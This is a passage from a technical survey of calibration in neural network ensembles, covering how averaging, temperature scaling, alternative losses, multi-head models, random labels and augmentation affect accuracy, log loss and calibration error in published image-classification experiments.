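The first term is the squared error of the forecasts. The second is the squared error they would have if their probabilities were correct. For a calibrated forecaster the two are equal and $D$ is zero. Overconfidence makes $D$ positive and underconfidence makes it negative. Now average several forecasts, and let $V$ be their mean squared spread around the average, which is the ambiguity from the squared-error identity. Averaging lowers the first term by $V$ and raises the second by $V$, so $D$ falls by $2V$. If every member is calibrated, the ensemble has $D = -2V$, which is below zero unless the members are identical. The disagreement that reduces the squared error therefore also makes a set of calibrated forecasts underconfident. ($D$ gives more weight to confident predictions, so it can be negative even when mean confidence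 exceeds accuracy, as with the five photographs.)

An example from Ranjan and Gneiting helps explain why averaging lowers confidence. An event's probability depends on the sum of two independent random numbers. One forecaster sees only the first number, the other sees only the second, and each gives the correct probability given what they know. Suppose both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and both turn out to be 1. Each forecaster then gives the event a 76% probability, so their average is also 76%. Someone who saw both numbers would give it 98%. Two separate pieces of evidence that both support the event justify more confidence than either does alone, but an average can't be higher than its highest input.

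Networks that learn from the same data share much of their information, so agreement between them should justify less extra confidence than in this example. Networks with different training objectives may rely on different features of an image. If they do, they are more like the two forecasters, and their plain average should be more underconfident.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the analysis from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. They found that linear pooling tends to widen the range of outcomes a forecast allows. Forecasters often make this range too narrow, which helps explain why plain averaging has worked so well in practice. To correct the averaged forecast, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proposed recalibrating it with a flexible curve based on the beta distribution.

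Wang (2026) describes what looks like a different cause in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*. The models in this paper come from separate organisations, and each reports the probability that is best for its own Brier score. According to Wang, if the models' beliefs are positively correlated, the average of their reports is systematically too low for an event that happens less than half the time. The proof assumes that the event's true probability is the plain average of the models' private beliefs. Under that assumption, the beliefs are generally not calibrated, although the reports are.

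Under this assumption, if an event happens 30% of the time, two models could have unrelated beliefs that average 0.3. When both beliefs are 0.5, the true probability is 0.5. But each model has access only to its own belief and must assume 0.3 for the other, so both report 0.4, which is too low. When both beliefs are 0.1, both models report 0.2, which is too high. The reports are too close to 0.3 in both directions, which is the same underconfidence as in a linear pool. The errors cancel over all cases because the average of correct conditional probabilities is always the base rate, so Wang's assumptions don't imply a systematic underestimate. The formula for more than two models is only a conjecture. The paper adds a setting in which underconfidence could matter, but it doesn't give a new reason for it.

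### Ten items and three members

An invented test of ten two-class items shows the effects on accuracy, NLL and ECE together. Every network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. A single network is right on eight items. Three weaker networks, averaged as an ensemble, are each right on seven, and the ensemble's result depends on how their nine mistakes overlap. If only one member is wrong on an item, the ensemble gives the true class a probability of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.633 and is still right, but if two are wrong, that probability falls to 0.367 and the ensemble is wrong.

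| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80% | 90% | 0.545 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble, all errors identical | 70% | 90% | 0.765 | 0.20 |
| Ensemble, 3 items with no error, 5 with one, 2 with two | 80% | 71% | 0.461 | 0.087 |
| Ensemble, 2 items with no error, 7 with one, 1 with two | 90% | 69% | 0.441 | 0.213 |
| Ensemble, no shared errors | 100% | 66% | 0.422 | 0.34 |

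When its members make identical errors, the ensemble is no better than one member. When the errors are partly shared, as in the third row, the ensemble matches the single network's accuracy and has a better NLL and a slightly better ECE. More diversity lowers the NLL further but raises the ECE to almost four times its lowest value. The ensemble in the last row is right every time with a mean confidence of only 66%. It has the best accuracy and NLL in the table but the worst ECE, so ranking these ensembles by ECE alone would favor the wrong one.

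### Tests on CIFAR-100

Wu and Gales tested four network designs on CIFAR-100, using 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. LeNet, a small design from 1998, is far weaker than the other three. The table compares single networks with ensembles of the same design, before temperature scaling.

| Design | Accuracy: single → ensemble | NLL: single → ensemble | ECE: single → ensemble |
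|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% → 49.2% | 2.265 → 1.974 | 2.9% → 11.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% → 81.3% | 1.059 → 0.670 | 11.7% → 2.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% → 82.7% | 0.898 → 0.631 | 9.4% → 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 80.1% → 83.5% | 0.799 → 0.623 | 4.8% → 3.2% |

Averaging improved accuracy and NLL for every design. It also improved the ECE of the three modern designs, whose single networks were overconfident. LeNet was already close to calibrated, and averaging made its ECE four times as large. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members with temperature scaling before averaging them, the ensembles were underconfident, including those of the modern designs.

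They then combined the four designs, representing each with an ensemble of ten networks that they had already calibrated. They compared equal weights with weights fitted to maximise the likelihood, which is the same as minimising NLL. The fitted weights were 0.49 for Wide ResNet-28, 0.30 for DenseNet-121, 0.19 for DenseNet-100 and 0.02 for LeNet. The arrows show the effect of one more round of temperature scaling on the combined prediction.

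| Combination | LeNet's weight | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 0.25 | 83.25% | 0.695 → 0.626 | 12.2% → 2.2% |
| Without LeNet, equal weights | – | 83.57% | 0.578 → 0.578 | 1.9% → 1.2% |
| All four, fitted weights | 0.02 | 83.75% | 0.577 → 0.570 | 2.2% → 1.2% |
| Without LeNet, fitted weights | – | 83.80% | 0.574 → 0.571 | 2.0% → 1.3% |

Giving LeNet equal weight lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the harm might have been missed if only accuracy had been measured. But it raised the NLL from 0.578 to 0.695 and the ECE from 1.9% to 12.2%. Temperature scaling then reversed most of the damage to calibration but only about three-fifths of the damage to NLL. With a weight of 0.02 and a final scaling, LeNet improved the NLL by less than 0.002. It differed from the other designs but was too weak for that difference to help much. All four designs shared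 a training objective, so this tests the effect of adding a much weaker member, not of using a new objective.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict the phase of El Niño up to 24 months ahead. The individual networks were well calibrated without any correction. The ensembles scored better overall than all of their members but had a worse ECE than almost all of them. The ensembles' confidence was too low, mainly in short-range forecasts. McAfee and Barnes still describe the ensembles as well calibrated, so the harm was modest.

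### Small training sets

Rahaman and Thiery studied ensembles of 30 networks trained on small sets of 500 to 5,000 images. Networks trained on so little data tend to overfit and become badly overconfident, so the researchers used mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. Mixup lowers confidence, sometimes so much that the networks are underconfident even before averaging. Each cell in the table lists results for a single network, the plain average, and the average after temperature scaling, in that order. Scaling after averaging does not change accuracy.

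| Training set | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects), 1,000 images | 78.7% → 80.9% | 0.796 → 0.753 → 0.638 | 14.5% → 18.2% → 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 66.5% → 70.7% | 1.037 → 0.961 → 0.916 | 7.3% → 13.9% → 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 46.8% → 55.3% | 2.180 → 1.911 → 1.787 | 5.4% → 17.8% → 2.1% |
| Retinal scans, 5,000 images | 61.3% → 64.4% | 0.657 → 0.641 → 0.637 | 3.0% → 4.9% → 2.9% |
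| MNIST (handwritten digits), 500 images | 89.3% → 90.5% | 0.375 → 0.351 → 0.306 | 6.4% → 8.4% → 2.1% |

On all five datasets, plain averaging improved accuracy and NLL but made ECE worse. Temperature scaling then lowered both NLL and ECE. On Imagenette, averaging lowered NLL by 0.043, and scaling lowered it by a further 0.115. Some of the improvement from scaling isn't due to the ensemble, because scaling can also help a single network.

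Calibration worsened as the ensemble grew. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 for one network to 0.432 for fifteen. The ten items showed the same pattern, with accuracy and the proper score improving while ECE got worse.

The effect also appeared on images corrupted with random noise, where averaging raised ECE from 6.6% to 15.1% and scaling the average reduced it to 1.7%. It also occurs with SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout, which need less compute than training networks separately and average predictions over several versions of one network's weights. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging raised ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout.

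### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

The clearest test of the order comes from Rahaman and Thiery, who trained networks on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 1.17 | 9.8% |
| Average of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 0.782 | 5.9% |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 1.07 | 2.1% |
| Average of networks that were each scaled first | 78.4% | 0.859 | 13.2% |
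| Average of unscaled networks, then scaled | 78.4% | 0.770 | 3.4% |

Scaling each network before averaging improved the individual networks, but it raised the ensemble's NLL from 0.782 to 0.859 and more than doubled its ECE, compared with averaging the unscaled networks. The ensemble's accuracy is 78.4%, 7.6 points above that of the single networks. Calibrated networks are only as confident as their own accuracy justifies, so averaging them produces an underconfident ensemble.

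Rahaman and Thiery use the first two rows to explain why so many people believed that averaging improves calibration in general. Early studies mostly used moderately overconfident networks, and averaging does improve calibration for those networks.

The ten items with partly shared errors give the same ranking. Each member is right on 70% of them, so scaling each one separately lowers its confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated. But the average of these calibrated members has an NLL of 0.558 and an ECE of 0.193. Both are worse than without scaling (0.461 and 0.087), and the NLL is even slightly worse than the single network's 0.545. Averaging first and then scaling with a temperature of about 0.52 gives an NLL of 0.424 and an ECE of 0.022. The single network also benefits from scaling, but its NLL only falls to 0.500. (These temperatures are fitted to the same ten items,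 which is acceptable for showing the arithmetic but not for a real evaluation.)

The result depends on whether the temperature is fitted to the ensemble's predictions or to each member's, not on whether it is applied before or after averaging. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) compares the two orders for VGG networks on CIFAR-100, using a single temperature chosen to give the best *ensemble* predictions in each case. It reports nearly equal NLLs, with scaling before averaging slightly ahead in most cases. Rahaman and Thiery also tried fitting a shared temperature to the ensemble and applying it to the members before averaging, and this worked about as well as scaling after averaging. The shared temperature left the members slightly overconfident, so their average came out nearly calibrated.

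Fitting a temperature to the ensemble requires held-out data. Rahaman and Thiery found that as few as 50 images were enough, though the results then varied with the choice of images. On CIFAR-10, the ECE after scaling was 4.9% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Reusing the training images didn't work. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so it sharpened the ensemble's predictions, whereas the overconfident single networks that Guo and colleagues studied needed softening.

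The measure used to choose the temperature also matters. Wu and Gales chose theirs to minimise ECE on the validation images. For the DenseNet-100 ensemble, scaling after averaging lowered the ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. They also tried six temperatures, one for each range of confidence, because a single temperature has to sharpen every prediction or soften every prediction. This lowered the ensemble's ECE further, to 1.3%, and its NLL to 0.678, still above the 0.670 without scaling.

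## Image experiments with a different loss or different labels for each member

Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence after training. Training with a different loss or different target labels also changes its confidence, and may change which images it gets wrong. An ensemble needs members that get different images wrong, because averaging can't correct a mistake that every member makes. In image experiments so far, the choice of loss has clearly affected confidence but has had much less effect on which images networks misclassify.

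### What a new loss does to one network

The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the same as the NLL when each image has one definite label. Label smoothing keeps this loss but mixes each label with an even spread over all $K$ classes:

$$t'_k = (1-\alpha)\,t_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.15$, the label 1 / 0 / 0 becomes 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05, so raising the labelled class's probability above 0.90 increases the loss. If images of a certain kind belong to one class 80% of the time, the best probability for that class under the smoothed labels is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.73. Smoothing would make an ideal network underconfident, but it can bring an overconfident one closer to calibration.

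Focal loss leaves the labels alone and shrinks the loss on images that the network already classifies well. If $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, the loss is

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma \ln p_y$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives cross-entropy. Setting $\gamma = 3$ reduces the loss from 1.20 to 0.41 when the true-class probability is 0.3, and from 0.105 to 0.0001 when it is 0.9. Raising the probability from 0.9 towards 1 therefore barely lowers the loss.

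In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine losses and regularisers, including label smoothing but not focal loss. They trained eight 50-layer networks on ImageNet with each. The table lists five of the nine. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, cosine softmax computes logits from angles rather than raw sizes, and the logit penalty adds the squared size of the logits to the loss.

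| Loss | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | NLL after temperature scaling | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.981 | 7.3% | 0.917 | 2.7% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.947 | 1.6% | 0.941 | 4.4% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.944 | 4.4% | 0.914 | 1.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.912 | 6.6% | 0.895 | 4.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 1.041 | 9.0% | 0.995 | 5.5% |

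Every alternative except squared error was significantly more accurate than cross-entropy, though never by more than 0.9 points. The logit penalty improved accuracy but gave the worst NLL and ECE of the losses with reported calibration. Label smoothing gave by far the best ECE before temperature scaling, but its NLL advantage over cross-entropy disappeared once both were scaled. Scaling also raised label smoothing's ECE from 1.6% to 4.4%, because the temperature was fitted to minimise NLL rather than ECE.

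In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, training 420 classifiers for eight tasks that included classifying mammograms, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. They tested the classifiers under realistic distribution shifts, such as a new scanner or location. They compared cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, and entropy regularisation, which lowers the loss for less certain predictions. They also tried combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation.

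Without recalibration, the combination gave networks trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. Its ECE was half that of cross-entropy on two tasks. Neither smoothing nor entropy regularisation was as reliable alone. After recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and accuracy was similar for all of them. A fitted temperature can therefore largely replace the main benefit of these losses.

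Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged random sets of three networks. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whatever the recalibration method. Without recalibration, ensembles trained with the combined loss were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks than those trained with cross-entropy, but had a worse ECE on familiar data on five tasks. All members of each ensemble used the same loss, so the result reflects better-behaved members rather than a mix of losses.

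Their results also qualify the earlier advice to fit the temperature to the ensemble. Scaling after averaging usually gave the lower ECE on familiar data, as expected from the theory, but scaling each member before averaging did better on shifted data in every task. This is probably because networks become overconfident on unfamiliar images, and the underconfidence from averaging calibrated members partly offsets this.

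### Mixing losses across separate networks

Kornblith and colleagues mixed networks trained with different losses. They first checked whether the loss affects which mistakes a network makes. For images that two networks both got wrong, they counted how often the networks chose the same wrong class. Networks trained with the same loss agreed more often than networks trained with different losses. The pattern was strong enough to sort nearly all the networks by loss using only their predictions.

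They then built ensembles of eight networks, four trained with one loss and four with another, and took the most common prediction. Mixing losses gave little accuracy benefit over eight networks trained with a single loss. The members weren't weak, since their accuracies were all within a point of each other. Voting also discards the networks' confidence, so the experiment doesn't measure whether mixing losses would have helped the NLL or calibration of an averaged prediction.

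The gain was small partly because random starting weights already produce a lot of disagreement. Even the two most similar networks in the study made different predictions on 13.9% of the images. But when Kornblith and colleagues compared ensembles of eight networks, using a single loss within each ensemble, the two least similar losses disagreed on only 11.5%. Much of the difference between any two networks is thus random variation that disappears in an ensemble. The theoretical case for mixing objectives depends on the remaining difference between the recipes' central predictions, which is modest for these losses.

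Kornblith and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same images at each layer. They found consistent differences between losses only in the last third of the layers, while the earlier layers were much the same under every loss. Ensemble members might therefore be able to share the earlier layers and use different losses only for the later ones, which would take far less compute than training several networks.

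### Several heads with different losses

Galdran, Verjans and colleagues (2023) took this idea to its extreme in *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration*. One shared network turns an image into a list of features. Several final layers, called heads, replace the usual single layer that converts those features into logits. Each head produces its own logits and probabilities, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of the probabilities.

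If all the heads have the same loss and make similar predictions, training updates them in the same way and they stay similar. Galdran and colleagues therefore gave each head a cross-entropy loss with its own class weights. In their example with four classes and two heads, mistakes on classes 1 and 3 count double for the first head and half for the second, and the reverse holds for classes 2 and 4. The assignment of classes to heads is random. If $\omega^m_y$ is head $m$'s weight for the true class and $\bar p_y$ the averaged probability, the total loss on one image is

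$$-\ln \bar p_y \;-\; \sum_m \omega^m_y \ln p^{(m)}_y$$

The first term trains the average and the others train the heads. The push on head $m$'s logits is then proportional to

$$\omega^m_y + \frac{p^{(m)}_y}{\sum_i p^{(i)}_y}$$

Suppose both heads give the true class, class 1, the same probability, so the fraction is ½ for each. With equal weights of 1, both heads would get a push of 1.5. With weights of 2 and ½, the first gets 2.5 and the second gets 1, so their probabilities move apart.

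The weights are meant to make each head worse. A head trained only on the weighted loss would learn probabilities proportional to the class weight times the true frequency. The table lists the probabilities each head would learn, and its NLL, for images that show class 1 in 70% of cases and class 2 in the other 30%.

| | Probability for class 1 | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (class 1 counts double) | 0.90 | 0.772 |
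| Head 2 (class 2 counts double) | 0.37 | 0.837 |
| Average of the two heads | 0.64 | 0.620 |
| Ordinary head, overconfident | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| Ordinary head, calibrated | 0.70 | 0.611 |

Both heads have a worse NLL than the overconfident ordinary head, and head 2 even chooses the wrong class more often than not. Their average still beats the overconfident head easily, because the two biases point in opposite directions. It doesn't beat a head that has learned the right probability. The method should therefore help where ordinary training leaves a network overconfident. (The term that trains the average, and the shared features, will soften these biases in a real network.)

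Galdran and colleagues tested the method on two medical image datasets. Chaoyang has 6,160 images of colon tissue in four classes, and some of its labels are ambiguous. Kvasir has 10,662 endoscopy images in 23 classes of very unequal size. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, NLL and ECE, in that order, before temperature scaling.

| | One head | Two heads, same loss | Four heads, different losses | Deep ensemble |
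|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, ResNet50 | 80.7% / 0.535 / 5.8% | 81.0% / 0.514 / 4.4% | 81.1% / 0.494 / 3.1% | 82.2% / 0.466 / 2.4% |
| Chaoyang, ConvNeXt | 81.9% / 0.510 / 6.9% | 81.9% / 0.467 / 4.3% | 82.2% / 0.447 / 1.8% | 83.0% / 0.461 / 5.2% |
| Chaoyang, Swin | 83.1% / 0.528 / 8.7% | 82.9% / 0.542 / 8.2% | 82.9% / 0.467 / 4.8% | 83.5% / 0.448 / 6.8% |
| Kvasir, ResNet50 | 89.9% / 0.419 / 6.3% | 89.8% / 0.343 / 4.5% | 90.0% / 0.300 / 2.2% | 90.8% / 0.321 / 3.8% |
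| Kvasir, ConvNeXt | 90.0% / 0.356 / 5.2% | 90.2% / 0.287 / 2.6% | 90.1% / 0.280 / 1.7% | 90.8% / 0.297 / 3.3% |
| Kvasir, Swin | 90.1% / 0.380 / 5.8% | 90.4% / 0.291 / 3.7% | 90.0% / 0.280 / 1.8% | 90.5% / 0.294 / 3.9% |

Four heads with different losses had lower NLL and ECE than one head in all six comparisons, while accuracy stayed within half a point. The deep ensemble was always the most accurate, but the four heads had a lower NLL in four of the six comparisons and a lower ECE in five, and they used little more computation than one network.

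It's harder to say how much of this comes from the different losses. The fairest comparison is between two heads with the same loss and two heads with different losses. The different losses gave better NLL and ECE in five of six cases, but most of the improvements in NLL were small. The exception was Swin on Chaoyang, where NLL fell from 0.542 to 0.461. No version had four heads with the same loss, so the four-head results don't separate the effect of more heads from that of different losses. The class weights should make the individual heads weaker, but the tables list only averaged predictions, so the published figures don't confirm this or show how much the heads disagreed.

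Temperature scaling a single-head network also gives most of the gain. Galdran and colleagues reported six such results, of which five are usable (the table for Kvasir repeats the ConvNeXt figures under Swin). The scaled single head had a lower ECE than the four unscaled heads in four of the five cases. The four heads had a lower NLL in four of the five, but only by 0.005 to 0.020. For ResNet50 on Kvasir, using four heads lowered the NLL by 0.119, and scaling a single head lowered it by 0.099. For Swin on Chaoyang, the scaled single head had an NLL of 0.425, lower than both the four heads and the unscaled deep ensemble.

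Galdran and colleagues switched from averaging probabilities to averaging logits so that they could apply temperature scaling to their own model. The switch reduced performance somewhat and wasn't necessary, because they could have scaled the logarithms of the averaged probabilities instead.

Label smoothing did surprisingly badly in the same tests. With ResNet50 on Chaoyang, it improved ECE from 5.8% to 2.6% but cut accuracy from 80.7% to 74.8% and raised the NLL to 0.643. On Kvasir, it more than doubled the ECE, to 14.6%. Galdran and colleagues attribute this to the unequal class sizes and the number of classes. The number of classes alone can't be the reason, because smoothing worked well on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

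### Shared weights and lost disagreement

Later work has mostly changed what makes the heads differ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, groups the multi-head model with other "last-layer ensembles" and discusses how much their members can differ when they share every feature. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes freezing a trained network and training new heads on it one at a time, each with its own design, augmentation or subset of the data.

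*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) uses heads that differ only in their random start, on a frozen network, as a lightweight baseline and identifies the shared features as their main limitation. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses the term "diversity collapse" for the tendency of heads with the same features, labels and loss to move towards the same predictions even when their weights differ. This happens to single-layer heads because their cross-entropy loss on fixed features is convex, so training moves every head towards the same minimum wherever it starts. Different class weights move that minimum, which makes changing the loss more useful here than it is for separate networks.

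Sharing can remove disagreement even when members differ in every layer. In BatchEnsemble, a popular low-cost method, all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $i$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple pattern built from two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had four members, and Monte Carlo dropout used four passes. All four methods used an 18-layer network and CIFAR-10, with the same loss for every member. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. This difference is zero when all members predict the same probabilities.

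| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement | NLL, heavily corrupted images | ECE, heavily corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 3.4% | – | 2.545 | 32.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 3.2% | 0.002 | 2.357 | 30.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.1% | 0.022 | 2.054 | 25.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.7% | 0.037 | 1.682 | 20.6% |

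BatchEnsemble hardly differed from the single network on any measure. On handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that its members had almost identical predictions and weights. The deep ensemble's members also shared an objective but disagreed about 18 times as much, so BatchEnsemble's shared weights are a more likely cause of this similarity than its shared objective. Monte Carlo dropout is closer to the case of weaker but more diverse members. It was slightly less accurate than the single network but had clearly better NLL and ECE.

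A variant of BatchEnsemble that adjusts individual filters raised disagreement from 0.002 to 0.010 but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.1%. The NLL stayed at 0.231, so the added diversity roughly offset the added weakness. Training took 61 minutes when every member learned from every image, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues accept that scale may explain much of the difference.

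Given these results, the gain from two heads with the *same* loss in the medical experiments seems surprising, because such heads should barely disagree. Some of that gain may come from a change in training rather than from averaging, because a two-head model has three loss terms where an ordinary network has one, which changes how strongly each image affects the shared layers.

### Random labels on unlabelled images

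A more drastic way to vary the objective is to give the members contradictory labels. Pitas and Arbel (2023) did this in *Something for (Almost) Nothing*, for cases where labelled images are scarce and unlabelled ones are plentiful. For each unlabelled image, they draw a different random class for each member. Each member is a separate network trained on the true labels and its own random ones. A tunable weight $\beta$ sets how much the random labels count, and $\beta = 0$ gives an ordinary deep ensemble.

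With ten members and ten classes, exactly one member gets the right label for each unlabelled image, although nobody knows which. This lets Pitas and Arbel calculate the members' disagreement about the true class without knowing the class. Their bound states that, with high probability,

$$\text{ensemble's NLL on new images} \;\le\; \text{members' average training NLL} \;-\; c\,V \;+\; \text{complexity}$$

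where the training NLL covers only the labelled images, $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the complexity term grows with the size of the members' weights. $V$ is half the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class, averaged over the unlabelled images. It works as a cautious estimate of the Jensen gap, because half the variance never exceeds the gap on any image. If $M$ members fit their random labels perfectly and there are $K \ge M$ classes, the expected value of $V$ is

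$$\frac{M-1}{2KM}$$

which is 0.045 for ten members and ten classes. The complexity term is the price. Members that memorise thousands of random labels may need larger weights, and the bound then promises less.

Pitas and Arbel tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 5,000 unlabelled images. The table shows the effect of adding random labels when there were only 1,000 labelled images. MLP is a plain network with two hidden layers.

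| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 52.2% → 51.4% | 2.198 → 1.650 | 18.4% → 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 39.8% → 40.1% | 2.197 → 1.767 | 23.8% → 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet22 | 52.9% → 52.6% | 1.714 → 1.449 | 9.6% → 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 15.1% → 14.7% | 9.434 → 4.846 | 30.1% → 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 10.2% → 10.3% | 5.926 → 4.171 | 25.3% → 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet22 | 13.6% → 13.4% | 7.700 → 4.892 | 19.7% → 13.5% |

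NLL and ECE improved in all six cases, and the members' predictions became more diverse, while accuracy barely changed. Pitas and Arbel report results only for whole ensembles, so the members' accuracy is unknown. They were very likely weaker, because 90% of their labels for the unlabelled images were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100.

The ordinary ensembles were a very weak baseline, though, because averaging ten networks had still left them far too confident. On CIFAR-100, all three had a higher NLL than the 4.61 that comes from giving all 100 classes equal probability, and two of the three were still above 4.61 after the improvement.

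Diversity, as the bound measures it, is also too small to explain the gains. On CIFAR-10 it can contribute at most 0.045, but NLL fell by 0.27 to 0.55. The true Jensen gap can be larger than the bound's estimate, though. Another likely cause is that the random labels act like label smoothing. On CIFAR-10 the ten members' labels for an unlabelled image are spread evenly over the ten classes, so their average pulls the ensemble towards equal probabilities for all classes on images much like the test images. If that is the main cause, temperature scaling might achieve much of the same improvement without unlabelled images, but the main experiments don't test a temperature-scaled ensemble.

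The advantage in calibration held on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at every severity, again with no change in accuracy. When Pitas and Arbel repeated the experiment with 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 40,000 labelled images, the improvement in ECE shrank as the training set grew. For ResNet22, it had disappeared by 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 but remained at that size on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. With large training sets, they saw no notable improvement, and forcing the members to learn random labels made calibration worse. They can't yet predict the training set size at which the improvement disappears for a new dataset, but tuning $\beta$ on validation images shows whether the random labels help.

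## Image experiments with different augmentation or pretraining for each member

Giving each member different augmentation or pretraining can affect which mistakes it makes more than changing the loss did, which mostly affected how confident networks were. Different augmentations have improved calibration slightly. Different pretraining has raised accuracy by as much as 7 points for a pair of about equally good networks, but few of these experiments also measured log loss or calibration.

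### A different augmentation severity for each member

Most augmentations can be mild or severe. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, gave each of four members its own severity. They used the weight-sharing method BatchEnsemble, whose members barely disagree when they all train in the same way. The experiment covered three methods:

- AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image, such as rotated ones. The four members used severities of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
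- Adversarial perturbation shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss.
- Stochastic depth skips some of the network's layers at random during training, so it alters the network rather than the image.

Each method had a control ensemble whose members were all trained the same way. For adversarial perturbation and stochastic depth, the control had the same average severity as the varied ensemble. For AugMix, every control member used severity 3, while the varied ensemble averaged 2.5, so the difference in average severity may affect that comparison. The arrows in the table run from the control to the varied ensemble.

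| | AugMix: accuracy | AugMix: ECE | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: ECE | Stochastic depth: accuracy | Stochastic depth: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% → 96.2% | 1.48% → 1.41% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 1.34% → 1.29% | 96.4% → 96.7% | 1.70% → 1.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% → 81.5% | 4.76% → 4.69% | 80.9% → 80.5% | 4.49% → 4.75% | 80.1% → 80.4% | 9.91% → 8.50% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 88.6% → 88.4% | 4.39% → 4.30% | 73.5% → 73.8% | 14.3% → 13.2% | 74.0% → 73.7% | 15.6% → 14.2% |
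| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 65.7% → 66.0% | 10.7% → 10.2% | 49.2% → 49.4% | 19.9% → 18.9% | 49.8% → 50.0% | 28.7% → 24.7% |

Varying the severity lowered the ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, including all six on corrupted images, though mostly by a percentage point or less. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its tables and conclusion both report a lower ECE. Accuracy rose in seven comparisons and fell in four. The largest drop in ECE, on corrupted CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, only partly reversed the increase that stochastic depth had caused, since a BatchEnsemble without it had an ECE of 19.9% on the same images.

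Using AugMix improved accuracy and calibration much more than varying it between members did. For a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10, AugMix raised accuracy from 73.5% to 86.8% and cut the ECE from 13.5% to 5.4%. An ensemble of four members with varied AugMix reached 88.4% and 4.3%. Stickland and Murray don't report NLL, the accuracy of each member or how much the members disagreed, so the experiment supports a small calibration benefit but doesn't show that diversity caused it.

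### Augmentations that blend labels

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues seem to contradict this result in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020). They trained ensembles with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Accuracy improved, but calibration on familiar images became much worse. The table gives their results for deep ensembles of four wide residual networks, in which every member used the same augmentation.

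| Augmentation | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10, corrupted: ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100, corrupted: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 96.7% | 0.8% | 9.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 83.9% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
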